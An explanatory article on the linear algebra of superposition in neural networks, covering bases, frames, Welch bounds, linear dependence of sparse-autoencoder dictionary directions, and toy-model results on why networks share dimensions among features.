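# Basis and frame: why superposed feature directions in neural networks are linearly dependent, and what that means for decomposing activations

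## What are a basis, a frame and a feature direction?

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, one list per layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, often describe such a list as a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each property of the input that the layer represents. If a layer represents more properties than its list has entries, the directions cannot all be independent. At least one is a weighted sum of the others, so different sets of weights can produce the same list. Mathematicians call a redundant set of directions an overcomplete frame if its weighted sums can still produce every possible list. In a basis, each list has exactly one set of weights.

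### Vectors, spans and bases

Suppose a layer produces d numbers for one input. These numbers are the coordinates of the *activation vector* h in d-dimensional space. The *inner product* of two vectors, ⟨u, v⟩, is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. A vector's inner product with itself is its squared length. For two vectors of length 1, the inner product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles (*orthogonal*), and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

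The *span* of a set of vectors is the set of all their weighted sums. The vectors are *linearly dependent* if some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, equals zero; otherwise they are independent. A *basis* is an independent set that spans the space. Every vector in the space can be written as a weighted sum of the basis vectors in exactly one way. There is at least one way because the basis spans the space, and there cannot be two because subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum equal to zero with weights not all zero. Every basis of a d-dimensional space has exactly d vectors, and any set of more than d vectors in that space is dependent.

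Let u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (1/2, √3/2), two unit vectors in the plane at 60° to each other, and let h = (2, √3). Only u₂ contributes to the second entry of h, so its coefficient must be 2. The first entry of 2u₂ is 1, so the coefficient of u₁ must be 1 to bring the total to 2. So h = u₁ + 2u₂, and no other coefficients work.

Because u₁ and u₂ are not orthogonal, the inner products of h with them differ from its coefficients. The inner products are 2 and 5/2, while the coefficients are 1 and 2. Each inner product also includes half of the other vector's coefficient, an error that interpretability researchers call interference or cross-talk. In an orthonormal basis, whose vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, the inner products equal the coefficients. Finding the coefficients in the 60° basis requires solving two equations, which have a single solution.

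### Frames

A frame keeps the spanning and drops the independence. Vectors w₁, …, wₙ form a *frame* if there are constants A and B, both greater than zero, such that for every h

A‖h‖² ≤ ⟨h, w₁⟩² + … + ⟨h, wₙ⟩² ≤ B‖h‖².

The sum in the middle measures how strongly the set as a whole responds to h. The lower bound ensures that, for every nonzero h, at least one member responds, and the upper bound limits how large the total response can be relative to the length of h.

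For finitely many vectors in a finite-dimensional space, the upper bound always holds, since *Geometrically Uniform Frames* points out that the sum of the squared lengths of the wᵢ works as B. The lower bound holds exactly when no nonzero vector is orthogonal to every wᵢ, that is, when the wᵢ span the space. So in finite dimensions a frame is a spanning set, and every basis is a frame. Heil's lecture notes, *Frames and Time-Frequency Analysis*, give this as an exercise and add that the best A and B are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of WWᵀ, where W has the wᵢ as columns. For the 60° pair these are 1/2 and 3/2.

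A frame is *tight* if A and B can be equal, so that the total response depends only on the length of h and not on where it points. Three vectors in the plane make the standard small example:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The three vectors have length 1 and are at 120° to one another, so each pair has inner product −1/2. They sum to zero, so they are linearly dependent. They span the plane, and any two of them form a basis for it. If W is the matrix with the three vectors as columns, WWᵀ is 3/2 times the identity matrix, so the vectors are a tight frame with frame bounds A = B = 3/2. Heil uses the same figure turned by 90° and calls it the Mercedes frame. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses exactly these coordinates to store the colours red, green and blue in two dimensions.

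To recover h from its inner products with the vectors wᵢ of a tight frame, we multiply each wᵢ by its inner product with h, add the results, and divide by A. For h = (2, √3), the inner products are 2, 1/2 and −5/2. Dividing them by A = 3/2 gives the coefficients 4/3, 1/3 and −5/3, and the weighted sum is h. Other coefficients also work, because adding the same number to all three leaves the sum unchanged.

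The inequality comes from Duffin and Schaeffer's *A class of nonharmonic Fourier series* (1952). Ordinary Fourier series build a function out of waves with evenly spaced frequencies, and Duffin and Schaeffer wanted to know what still holds when the spacing is irregular. Function spaces have infinitely many dimensions, in which a spanning set may fail to be a frame, so the two bounds exclude some spanning sets. According to *The Art of Frame Theory*, hardly anyone outside nonharmonic Fourier series used the idea until 1986, when Daubechies, Grossmann and Meyer revived it at the start of research on wavelets.

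Interpretability papers often use the phrase "overcomplete basis". *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), for instance, describes a network learning "an overcomplete basis of non-orthogonal features". Strictly, the phrase is a contradiction, because an overcomplete set has more vectors than dimensions and so cannot be linearly independent, as a basis must be. "Overcomplete frame" is accurate if the directions span the space, and "dictionary" is safe whether or not they do. "Frame" can also mislead, because in geometry a *k-frame* is an ordered list of k linearly *independent* vectors. In that sense, a d-frame is a basis of d-dimensional space, and the three vectors above are not a 3-frame.

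### Features as directions

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". This definition is less settled than those of linear algebra. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic paper on small networks trained with synthetic data, considers three definitions. "Any function of the input" is too broad, since the mixture cat + car would count as a feature just as much as cat and car do. "Any property that humans can interpret" is too narrow, because a protein-folding network might use some chemical structure that nobody yet understands. The paper uses the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but acknowledges that this is slightly circular.

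However one defines features, the usual model of how a layer stores them is additive. Each feature i has a value xᵢ on the current input and a fixed *feature direction* wᵢ, and the activation vector is the sum

h = Wx = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ,

with n features and a matrix W of d rows and n columns. If the three vectors at 120° are feature directions and an input has feature values x = (2, 1, 0), then h = 2w₁ + w₂ = (3/2, √3/2). The values themselves may depend on the input in a complicated, nonlinear way. Only the step from values to activation is linear.

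The *linear representation hypothesis* is the assumption that trained networks work like this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), states it relative to a list of input properties. It says there are directions such that the activation approximately equals their sum, each weighted by the value of its property. The substantive claim is that the weights are the values of the properties. The existence of a decomposition is not evidence for this, because once the columns of W span the space, every activation equals Wx for some x.

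Elhage and colleagues support the hypothesis with the arithmetic of word embeddings (vectors that represent words), in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". They also expect features to be stored linearly because a typical layer begins with a linear map, so a neuron there can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step, while a feature stored another way would take more steps. However, Ivanitskiy and colleagues note recent findings of interpretable features whose geometry is more complicated than a single direction. The hypothesis is probably a good approximation for many features, with exceptions.

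A researcher studying a trained network has a large collection of activation vectors but doesn't know W or x. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that estimates both. Its encoder multiplies h by a matrix, adds a constant vector and usually applies ReLU, which replaces negative entries with zero. The result is a code with one entry, or *latent*, for each direction in a learned dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value and adds up the results, usually with another constant vector, to approximate h. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to bring this approximation close to h, while a penalty or a hard limit keeps most latents at zero on any one input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder on a small one-layer language model. Anthropic's summary of the paper reports that it decomposed 512 neurons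 into more than 4,000 features. That many directions in a 512-dimensional space must be linearly dependent. The training objective measures only reconstruction and sparsity, so it doesn't show whether the network itself uses each direction as a feature.

### Mixed neurons, overlapping directions, dependent directions

Researchers turned to dictionaries of this kind because single neurons were hard to interpret. A neuron is one coordinate of a layer, though Elhage and colleagues use the word only for layers where the architecture makes the coordinate axes special, typically by applying a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. A *polysemantic neuron* responds to several unrelated features. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean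 text, and one in a vision model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Such neurons can appear even when the network has enough dimensions for all its features, as an example in Shi and colleagues shows. Two features initially lie along the axes of a plane, so each neuron carries one feature. Both directions are then rotated by 45°, to (1/√2, 1/√2) and (−1/√2, 1/√2). Feature values of 3 and 1 now give h = (√2, 2√2). Both neurons respond to both features, and each looks polysemantic, because the feature directions no longer line up with the neurons. The directions are still orthogonal, so the inner products of h with them are exactly 3 and 1, with no cross-talk.

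Overlap between directions is a stronger condition than mixing within neurons, and linear dependence is stronger still. If two directions have a nonzero inner product, some coordinate must be nonzero in both, so at least one neuron carries both features. If a set of nonzero directions is dependent, some pair in it must overlap, because nonzero orthogonal vectors are always independent. Neither converse is true. The rotated pair has mixed neurons but no overlap, and the 60° pair overlaps but is still independent, so it is a basis and its coefficients are unique.

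| Feature directions in the plane | Neurons that mix features | Orthogonal | Independent | Frame bounds A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | none | yes | yes | 1, 1 |
| The same pair rotated by 45° | both | yes | yes | 1, 1 |
| Two directions at 60°, one on an axis | one | no | yes | 1/2, 3/2 |
| Three directions at 120° | both | no | no | 3/2, 3/2 |

The last column shows that tightness does not indicate linear independence. The only dependent set in the table is tight, and the 60° basis is independent but not tight.

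Published definitions of superposition differ. Elhage and colleagues define it as having more features than dimensions, and their formal criterion is that WᵀW, the table of inner products between feature directions, has no inverse. This happens exactly when the directions are linearly dependent. The 60° pair is not in superposition by this criterion, because its WᵀW has determinant 3/4 and is therefore invertible. One should apply the test only to features that the network stores, because a feature it does not represent has a column of zeros in W, which alone makes WᵀW non-invertible. Directions can also be dependent without outnumbering the dimensions. For example, (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are two dependent directions in a plane.

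Shi and colleagues adopt a definition of superposition from Prieto and co-authors that has two requirements. Every feature in the set must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder must recover all their values to a stated accuracy. The 60° pair meets both requirements, since solving two equations recovers its coefficients exactly, but it stores no more features than the plane has dimensions. The recovery requirement is worth keeping, because directions whose values can't be recovered store nothing usable. The definition should also require more features than dimensions, because otherwise it would cover ordinary bases. In this combined sense, *superposition* means representing more features than dimensions along overlapping directions, with the features still recoverable.

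## How can directions be nearly orthogonal and still linearly dependent?

Any set of more than d directions in d dimensions is linearly dependent, however close to orthogonal its members are. The n directions, as columns of W, are dependent if Wx = 0 for some nonzero vector of coefficients x. This equation is a system of d equations, one per coordinate, in n unknowns. Solving one equation for one unknown and substituting into the rest removes that unknown, so d equations remove at most d unknowns. At least n − d unknowns stay free, and any values for them, including nonzero ones, give a solution. The solutions form the *null space* of W, whose dimension is n minus the rank of W (its number of linearly independent columns). The rank is at most d, so the null space has dimension at least n − d.

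The argument uses only the shape of W, so the directions are linearly dependent however they are arranged or trained. Training can change which coefficient vectors lie in the null space, but its dimension is always at least n − d. For the three vectors at 120°, the null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 1). In the colour example of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, a dark red, (1/3, 0, 0), and a salmon, (1, 2/3, 2/3), have the same representation in the plane because they differ by 2/3 in every coefficient.

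Three vectors at 120° in a plane are far from orthogonal, but the angles in the equivalent arrangement approach 90° as the dimension grows. In 768 dimensions, the arrangement has 769 unit vectors, which point from the center of a regular simplex to its corners. Every pair has inner product −1/768, so each angle is within a tenth of a degree of 90°. The vectors are still linearly dependent, because they sum to exactly zero. The squared length of the sum is 769, from the inner product of each vector with itself, plus 769 × 768 × (−1/768) = −769 from the pairs. Each vector's 768 small overlaps with the others add up to −1, which cancels its inner product of 1 with itself.

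How many small overlaps does a dependence need? Let μ be the *coherence* of a set of unit vectors, the largest absolute inner product between two of them. Suppose m of the vectors have a weighted sum of zero, with no weight equal to zero, and take the inner product of that sum with the vector whose weight c is largest in size. The vector itself contributes c, and the other m − 1 vectors contribute at most μ|c| each. They can cancel c only if (m − 1)μ is at least 1, so

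m ≥ 1 + 1/μ.

*Equiangular tight frames that contain regular simplices* (Fickus, Jasper and colleagues, 2017) takes this bound from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse vectors from few measurements. Under the bound, near-orthogonality guarantees independence only if all overlaps are below about one divided by the number of vectors. For 24,576 vectors, that threshold is about 0.00004.

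### The smallest possible overlaps

The table of inner products G = WᵀW, called the *Gram matrix*, shows how much overlap is unavoidable when directions outnumber dimensions. Shi and colleagues derive the minimum from its eigenvalues. For unit vectors every diagonal entry of G is 1, so the eigenvalues sum to n. Since G has rank at most d, at most d of its eigenvalues are nonzero. The sum of squares of d numbers with a given total is smallest when the numbers are equal, so the squared eigenvalues sum to at least d(n/d)² = n²/d. This sum also equals the sum of the squares of all entries of G, of which the diagonal accounts for n. The rest is the total squared overlap, with each pair counted twice:

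Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² over i ≠ j ≥ n²/d − n = n(n − d)/d.

Equality holds exactly when all d eigenvalues equal n/d, meaning the directions form a tight frame. The three vectors at 120° have six ordered pairs, each with squared overlap 1/4. These sum to 3/2, the minimum for n = 3 and d = 2.

Dividing the total by the n(n − 1) ordered pairs gives a minimum for the average squared overlap. The largest overlap cannot be below the root of that average, so

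μ ≥ √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))).

This is the *Welch bound*. Strohmer and Heath show in *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication* that a set of unit vectors reaches it if and only if the set is an *equiangular tight frame*, meaning a tight frame in which every pair has the same absolute inner product. Tightness alone isn't enough, because it limits the total overlap without controlling how that overlap is distributed among pairs. For example, 32 copies of one orthonormal basis of 768-dimensional space form a unit-norm tight frame and so have the smallest possible total overlap, but each vector coincides with 31 others, so the coherence is 1.

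Equiangular tight frames are rare. A real one with n vectors in d dimensions requires n to be at most d(d + 1)/2, and Strohmer and Heath note that many sizes below this limit are also impossible. For example, five vectors in three dimensions would need overlaps of 1/√6 ≈ 0.41, but the best arrangement has a largest overlap of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. Fickus and colleagues cite a known condition that rules out many sizes. When n > d ≥ 2 and n is neither d + 1 nor 2d, a real equiangular tight frame can exist only if the inverse of the Welch bound is an odd integer. Five vectors in three dimensions fail this condition because the inverse is √6, which is not an integer.

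### 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions

These sizes come from a real case. *GPT2 Small SAEs* describes twelve sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They decompose its *residual stream*, the 768-dimensional vector that successive layers read and add to, and each has 32 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions. The page for Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* gives the exact number of latents, 24,576. The null space of such a dictionary has dimension at least 24,576 − 768 = 23,808, so at least 31 of every 32 dimensions of coefficient space have no effect on the activation.

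The Welch bound for these sizes is about 0.036, which corresponds to an angle of about 88°. Its inverse is about 28.16, which isn't an odd integer, so no equiangular tight frame of this size exists and the best possible coherence is somewhat higher. The bound is already close to 1/√d, which it never exceeds however large n becomes. It is therefore a weak bound for very large sets, whose minimum coherence keeps rising towards 1.

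Random directions give an upper bound on the lowest achievable coherence, because any coherence they achieve is possible. The overlap of two random unit vectors averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d, here also about 0.036. But 24,576 vectors make about 300 million pairs, and some of these will overlap much more than that. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the distribution of the smallest angle when both the number of vectors and the dimension grow. Its formula gives a largest overlap of about 0.21 for these sizes, an angle of 78°. The lowest achievable coherence is therefore between 0.036 and about 0.21.

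Trained vectors need not come near either figure. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, measured the cosines between the input embeddings of several language models, which are the vectors that represent single tokens (words or word fragments) before the model adds context. For GPT-2 small the mean cosine was 0.27, which makes the average squared overlap more than fifty times the minimum. For a version of RoBERTa, another language model with 768 dimensions, the mean was only 0.02. Training a language model therefore does not by itself spread its vectors out as far as possible. These numbers do not measure the overlap between features, because token embeddings are probably mixtures of many feature directions, as Luisto suggests.

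### Why exponentially many directions fit

For a fixed limit on the overlaps, the number of directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. The usual reference is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984. For any n points and tolerance ε, the lemma gives a linear map into a space of dimension d, where d is of order (log n)/ε², that changes every distance between the points by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose the points are the origin and the n standard basis vectors of n-dimensional space. The map sends the basis vectors to the columns of its matrix W. The columns' lengths, which are their distances from the origin, stay close to 1, and the distances between them stay close to √2, so their inner products must be close to 0. Since d only has to grow like log n for fixed ε, n can grow exponentially with d.

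An argument using random directions, similar to one in an informal note by Edmonds (2024), *Random Superposition*, gives a usable lower bound on how many nearly orthogonal directions fit in d dimensions. Two random unit vectors overlap by more than δ in absolute value with probability at most 2e^(−dδ²/2). Since n vectors form fewer than n²/2 pairs, the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than δ is below n²e^(−dδ²/2). If n is at most e^(dδ²/4), this expected number is less than 1, so some choice of n vectors has no such pair.

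In 768 dimensions, this argument guarantees about 32 million directions with overlaps up to 0.3 and about 2,200 with overlaps up to 0.2. For overlaps up to 0.1 it guarantees only six, far fewer than the 768 that fit with no overlap at all. Luisto notes that the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma also tends to give poor estimates below several thousand dimensions. In GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions, the argument guarantees about 22 trillion directions with overlaps up to 0.1. The number of directions does grow exponentially with dimension, but at the width of a small language model this helps only if fairly large overlaps are acceptable.

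These results all concern pairs of directions, but an activation is a sum of several directions, and separating every pair does not guarantee that different sums are distinct. The three vectors at 120° are as far apart as three unit vectors in a plane can be, yet they sum to zero, which is also the activation when no features are active. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma does not contradict this, because it covers only the distances among a finite set of points. A linear map W into fewer dimensions cannot preserve every distance, because its null space contains a nonzero vector x, and W maps both x and the origin to zero.

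The small overlaps also add up. Edmonds notes that if k other features are active with value 1, the cross-talk in one feature's inner product can reach k times the largest overlap, although with random signs most of it cancels and the typical size grows only like √k. With overlaps of 0.036, 28 active features could produce cross-talk of about 1 if all their overlaps had the same sign, which is as large as the signal from a feature that is present. With random signs, the cross-talk would typically be about 0.2.

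### Dependence that is spread out or concentrated

In a unit-norm tight frame one can write the dependence down. The reconstruction rule for tight frames, applied to wᵢ with A = n/d, gives (n/d)wᵢ as the sum of all the directions weighted by their inner products with wᵢ. One term of that sum is wᵢ itself. Moving it to the other side and dividing gives

wᵢ = 1/(n/d − 1) × Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ wⱼ, summed over j ≠ i.

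Each direction wᵢ is a weighted sum of the others, where each weight is the other direction's overlap with wᵢ times a constant factor. For the three vectors at 120°, the factor is 2 and each overlap is −1/2, so w₁ = −w₂ − w₃. For 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions, the factor is 1/31 and a typical overlap is 0.036, so a typical weight is about 0.001. Each of the other directions contributes little, but their weighted sum equals wᵢ exactly.

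The Gram matrix G also shows that nearly orthogonal vectors can be linearly dependent. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe the Gram matrix of an equiangular tight frame as a low-rank approximation, entry by entry, to the identity matrix. This is true to some degree of any low-coherence set of unit vectors, because G has ones on the diagonal and small numbers elsewhere. If a coefficient vector x has a single nonzero entry, Gx is therefore close to x in every entry. But the eigenvalues of the identity are all 1, while those of G for a tight frame of this size are 32, repeated 768 times, and 0, repeated 23,808 times. For any nonzero x in the null space, Gx is zero. Such an x must have enough nonzero entries for the small off-diagonal terms to add up and cancel the diagonal ones.

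The number of directions in the shortest dependence depends on how the directions are arranged. If the 32 orthonormal bases are each rotated at random instead of copied from the first, they still form a unit-norm tight frame. Each of the 31 other bases can rebuild wᵢ exactly from its own 768 vectors, and the formula above averages these 31 reconstructions. Any one reconstruction gives a dependence among 769 directions, with typical weights of 0.036. No dependence is shorter, because with probability 1 any 768 of the directions are independent. If the bases are copies, the formula still averages 31 reconstructions, but each is a single vector equal to wᵢ, so the shortest dependence has two directions.

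| Directions | Dimension of null space | Largest overlap | Smallest dependent group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 at 120° in the plane | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 769 simplex directions in 768 dimensions | 1 | 0.0013 | 769 |
| 32 copies of one basis of 768 dimensions | 23,808 | 1 | 2 |
| 32 randomly rotated bases of 768 dimensions | 23,808 | about 0.2 | 769 |

The null space has the same dimension in the last two rows, so counting directions and dimensions cannot determine how concentrated the dependence is. Pairwise overlaps give only a lower bound on the size of a dependent group, m ≥ 1 + 1/μ. By this bound, three directions can be dependent only if some pair has an overlap of at least 1/2, so low coherence rules out a dependence that small. For the rotated bases, the bound is only six, while the smallest dependent group has 769 members. Some equiangular tight frames reach the bound because they contain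 a regular simplex of 1 + 1/μ vectors. Fickus and colleagues call these frames the "worst of the best" because they have the lowest possible coherence but also the smallest dependent groups that this coherence allows.

Suppose that w₁ and w₂ are orthogonal and w₃ = (w₁ + w₂)/√2. The activation √2w₃ equals w₁ + w₂, so it can be described with either one active feature or two, and both descriptions are sparse. In the rotated bases, replacing one active direction takes at least 768 others, so a limit of a few dozen active features rules out the replacement. Whether sparse codes are unique therefore depends on the number of directions in the smallest linearly dependent set, which is called the *spark*.

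## Why would a network represent more features than it has dimensions?

A layer with fewer dimensions than useful features can either drop some features, so later layers cannot access their values, or give features overlapping directions, which causes cross-talk. The damage from cross-talk depends on how often the overlapping features are active together and how the next layer reads them. A case with two features and one dimension is enough to work out the trade-off exactly.

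### Two features in one dimension

Suppose two independent features each take the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The layer can store the first and drop the second. A readout that always outputs 0 for the dropped feature has a squared error of 1 whenever that feature is present, so the expected squared error is p. The layer can instead store the features in opposite directions, +1 and −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂. The readout then estimates x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h).

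Shi and colleagues work through the four possible inputs. If only the first feature is present, h = 1 and the estimates are (1, 0). If only the second is present, h = −1 and the estimates are (0, 1). If neither is present, h = 0 and the estimates are (0, 0). The readout fails only when both are present, because their contributions cancel, so h = 0 and the estimates are again (0, 0). This happens with probability p² and gives an error of 1 for each feature, so the total expected error is 2p². Dropping one feature instead gives an expected error of p, which is larger than 2p² whenever p is below 1/2. At p = 0.01, the expected error is 0.01 from dropping a feature and 0.0002 from sharing the dimension.

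Shi and colleagues add that there is a better guess for the dropped feature than 0. Guessing its mean lowers the error to p(1 − p), and sharing then has the lower error only if p is below 1/3. But the shared readout can also use a constant when h = 0, namely the probability that both features are present given that h = 0. Its total error becomes 2p²(1 − p)²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which is less than p(1 − p) for every p between 0 and 1 except 1/2, where the two are equal. With the best constants on both sides, sharing therefore never has a larger error than dropping a feature.

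The gain depends on the ReLU. Each feature contributes half of the variance of h, so the best linear readout of either feature explains exactly half of that feature's variance, whatever p is. The total error across both features is p(1 − p), the same as from dropping one feature and guessing its mean. A linear readout makes errors even when only one feature is active, because that feature also changes the estimate of the other. The ReLU readout makes errors only when both are active, and it explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or 99% at p = 0.01. Researchers often test for a feature by training a linear readout, called a linear probe, to predict it. A mediocre probe score therefore doesn't show that the feature is missing.

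The ReLU trick also requires that the features are never negative, because x₁ = −1 would produce the same h as x₂ = 1.

Whether two features should share a dimension depends on their importance as well as their rarity. If errors on the second feature count only a tenth as much, dropping it gives a loss of 0.1p, while sharing with the original readouts gives 1.1p². Sharing therefore has the lower loss only when p is below 1/11.

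### What the toy models learned

Training need not find the cheaper arrangement. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic features to see what it does find. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, its *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the n feature values into d numbers, h = Wx, and estimates them as

ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Entry i of WᵀWx is the inner product of wᵢ with h, which includes any cross-talk, and the constants b can cancel small amounts of it. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

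When a network has two dimensions for five features of varying importance, how many it represents depends on how sparse they are. If the features are always active, the network gives orthogonal directions to the two most important and does not represent the other three, much as a linear model would. If they are sparse, it represents more of them along overlapping directions. With equal importance and each feature active 5% of the time, the five directions form a regular pentagon. Suppose the directions are unit vectors and only one feature is active, with value 1. The inner products are then 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU removes the negative ones. The trained networks remove some of the positive cross-talk with a slightly negative bias b, and lengthen the vectors to compensate for how much b lowers the active feature's output.

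In a larger model with 20 features in five dimensions, the less important features overlap first as sparsity rises, and the overlap gradually spreads to the most important. The changes can be abrupt. When Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and relative importance of two features in one dimension, the best solution jumped between dropping one feature and storing both in opposite directions. We would expect this from the calculation above, because each arrangement has its own loss, and the arrangement with the lowest loss changes at a definite value of p.

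To describe the geometry, Elhage and colleagues define the *dimensionality* of a feature as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ ⟨ŵᵢ, wⱼ⟩²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes wᵢ itself. A feature orthogonal to all others has Dᵢ = 1. A feature that shares its line with an equal and opposite one has Dᵢ = 1/2. In a tight frame of unit vectors the sum is n/d, so every member has dimensionality d/n. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the trained features clustered at particular fractions, each of which corresponds to a regular shape.

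| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each | Smallest dependent group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 3 |

The networks placed many such shapes in mutually orthogonal subspaces, so features in different shapes did not interfere with each other. The linear dependence among the directions therefore arises within individual shapes. A layer of opposite pairs has a spark of 2, the lowest possible value for nonzero directions, but these networks can still recover their features because the features are never negative and are rarely active at the same time.

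Elhage and colleagues suspect that the polygons are partly peculiar to the toy model, so it is doubtful how much of this carries over to real networks. Besides causing ordinary errors, the overlap lets an adversary change one feature's readout through many others. Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed.

### When sharing is optimal

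*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) analyzes how a network should divide its d dimensions among features to minimize loss. A feature's *capacity*, which is the same quantity as its dimensionality, lies between 0 and 1, and the capacities of all features sum to at most d. At the optimum, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature has a dimension to itself if extra capacity would reduce the loss by more than this amount even when the feature is at full capacity, and it is not represented if extra capacity would reduce the loss by less even when it has none. Sharing requires diminishing returns. If each increase in a feature's capacity reduced the loss by more than the last, moving capacity from one sharing feature to another could always lower the loss, so sharing would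 not be optimal.

They solve one case exactly. The network must compute Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, but it has only d neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of the features. Its output is ‖Wx‖² plus a constant. This contains the wanted terms ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ² and also unwanted products ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩xᵢxⱼ for every overlapping pair. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

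(κ − 1) Σ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² over i ≠ j,

where κ is the *kurtosis*, the average of xᵢ⁴. Rare, large values make κ high. Errors in the wanted terms then weigh more heavily than the unwanted products, which are nonzero only when two features are active at once.

Sharing dimensions is optimal only if the kurtosis κ exceeds 3, its value for a normal distribution. At or below 3, the d most important features each get a whole dimension and the rest get nothing. Above 3, features share if their importance lies between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ, where λ is set so that the capacities add up to d. If a feature is nonzero with probability p, and its nonzero values have a fixed size and are equally likely to be positive or negative, its kurtosis is 1/p, so sharing requires p below 1/3. At p = 0.01, features whose importance is as low as about 2% of λ still get some capacity.

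These features can be positive or negative, so the benefit of sharing dimensions in this model does not come from the non-negativity that the opposite pair needed. The optimal directions also form one large overlapping block instead of many small polygons. Sparsity favours sharing in both models, but the shapes depend on the architecture, and so does the number of directions in the smallest linearly dependent set.

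### Correlated features

Both models mostly assume independent features, but the properties of text are far from independent. If two features always have the same value, a network can store both in one dimension with w₁ = w₂ = 1/√2, so that h = (x₁ + x₂)/√2. The inner product of h with either direction is (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is the correct value because x₁ = x₂. Half of each readout is cross-talk from the other feature, and without it the readout would be half the correct value.

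*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) generalises this. If the coefficient vectors in the data lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions, a linear readout can recover all of them exactly, even though the n directions are dependent. W still has a null space, but no two of these coefficient vectors differ by a vector in it. This arrangement also needs smaller weights, because the squared lengths of the directions sum to at most d, compared with roughly n if each feature keeps a direction of length about 1. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours it.

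Prieto and colleagues tested the idea on real text with known features. Each input recorded which of 10,000 frequent words occurred in a stretch of Wikipedia, and the network had the same form as that of Elhage and colleagues. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months tend to occur together. No two of these directions were orthogonal, yet a linear readout explained 98% of the variance in the month features. The direction for "December" also raised the readout for "Christmas". Elhage and colleagues had found that their networks tended to make correlated features orthogonal where space allowed. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier synthetic data, whose variance was not concentrated in a few directions.

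In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear readout. A word counted as recovered if the readout explained at least half of its variance. By this lenient threshold, the network represents several times more words than it has dimensions.

The results for "Beatles" and the band members' surnames make the threshold look even more lenient. In normal contexts, the network explained over half the variance of each word, but given any one of them alone, it reconstructed almost nothing. These words pass the recovery test largely because the network infers them from the surrounding words. It is hard to say whether that counts as representing a word or as guessing it well, and the number of features depends on the answer.

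### Evidence from trained language models

The toy-model results show that superposition can arise from ordinary training. The evidence on whether language models use it is less direct because nobody has a list of their features.

Sparse decompositions provide one kind of evidence. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite work by Arora and co-authors, which found that the vector for a word with several meanings is approximately a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. The vector for "tie", for example, combines directions close to clothing words and to words about competition records. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also cite sparse autoencoders that split activations of the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B into interpretable parts. These results are more likely if activations are sparse sums of many feature directions than if they have no sparse structure.

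The researcher chooses a dictionary's width before training, so the number of latents doesn't measure how many features the network has. Bloom, for example, gave the GPT-2 dictionaries 24,576 latents, 32 times the layer's width. A wider dictionary also need not separate meanings any better. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined GPT-2 dictionaries with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents. Between 18% and 32% of the active latents in each layer failed to distinguish different senses of the same word, and quadrupling the width left these figures nearly unchanged.

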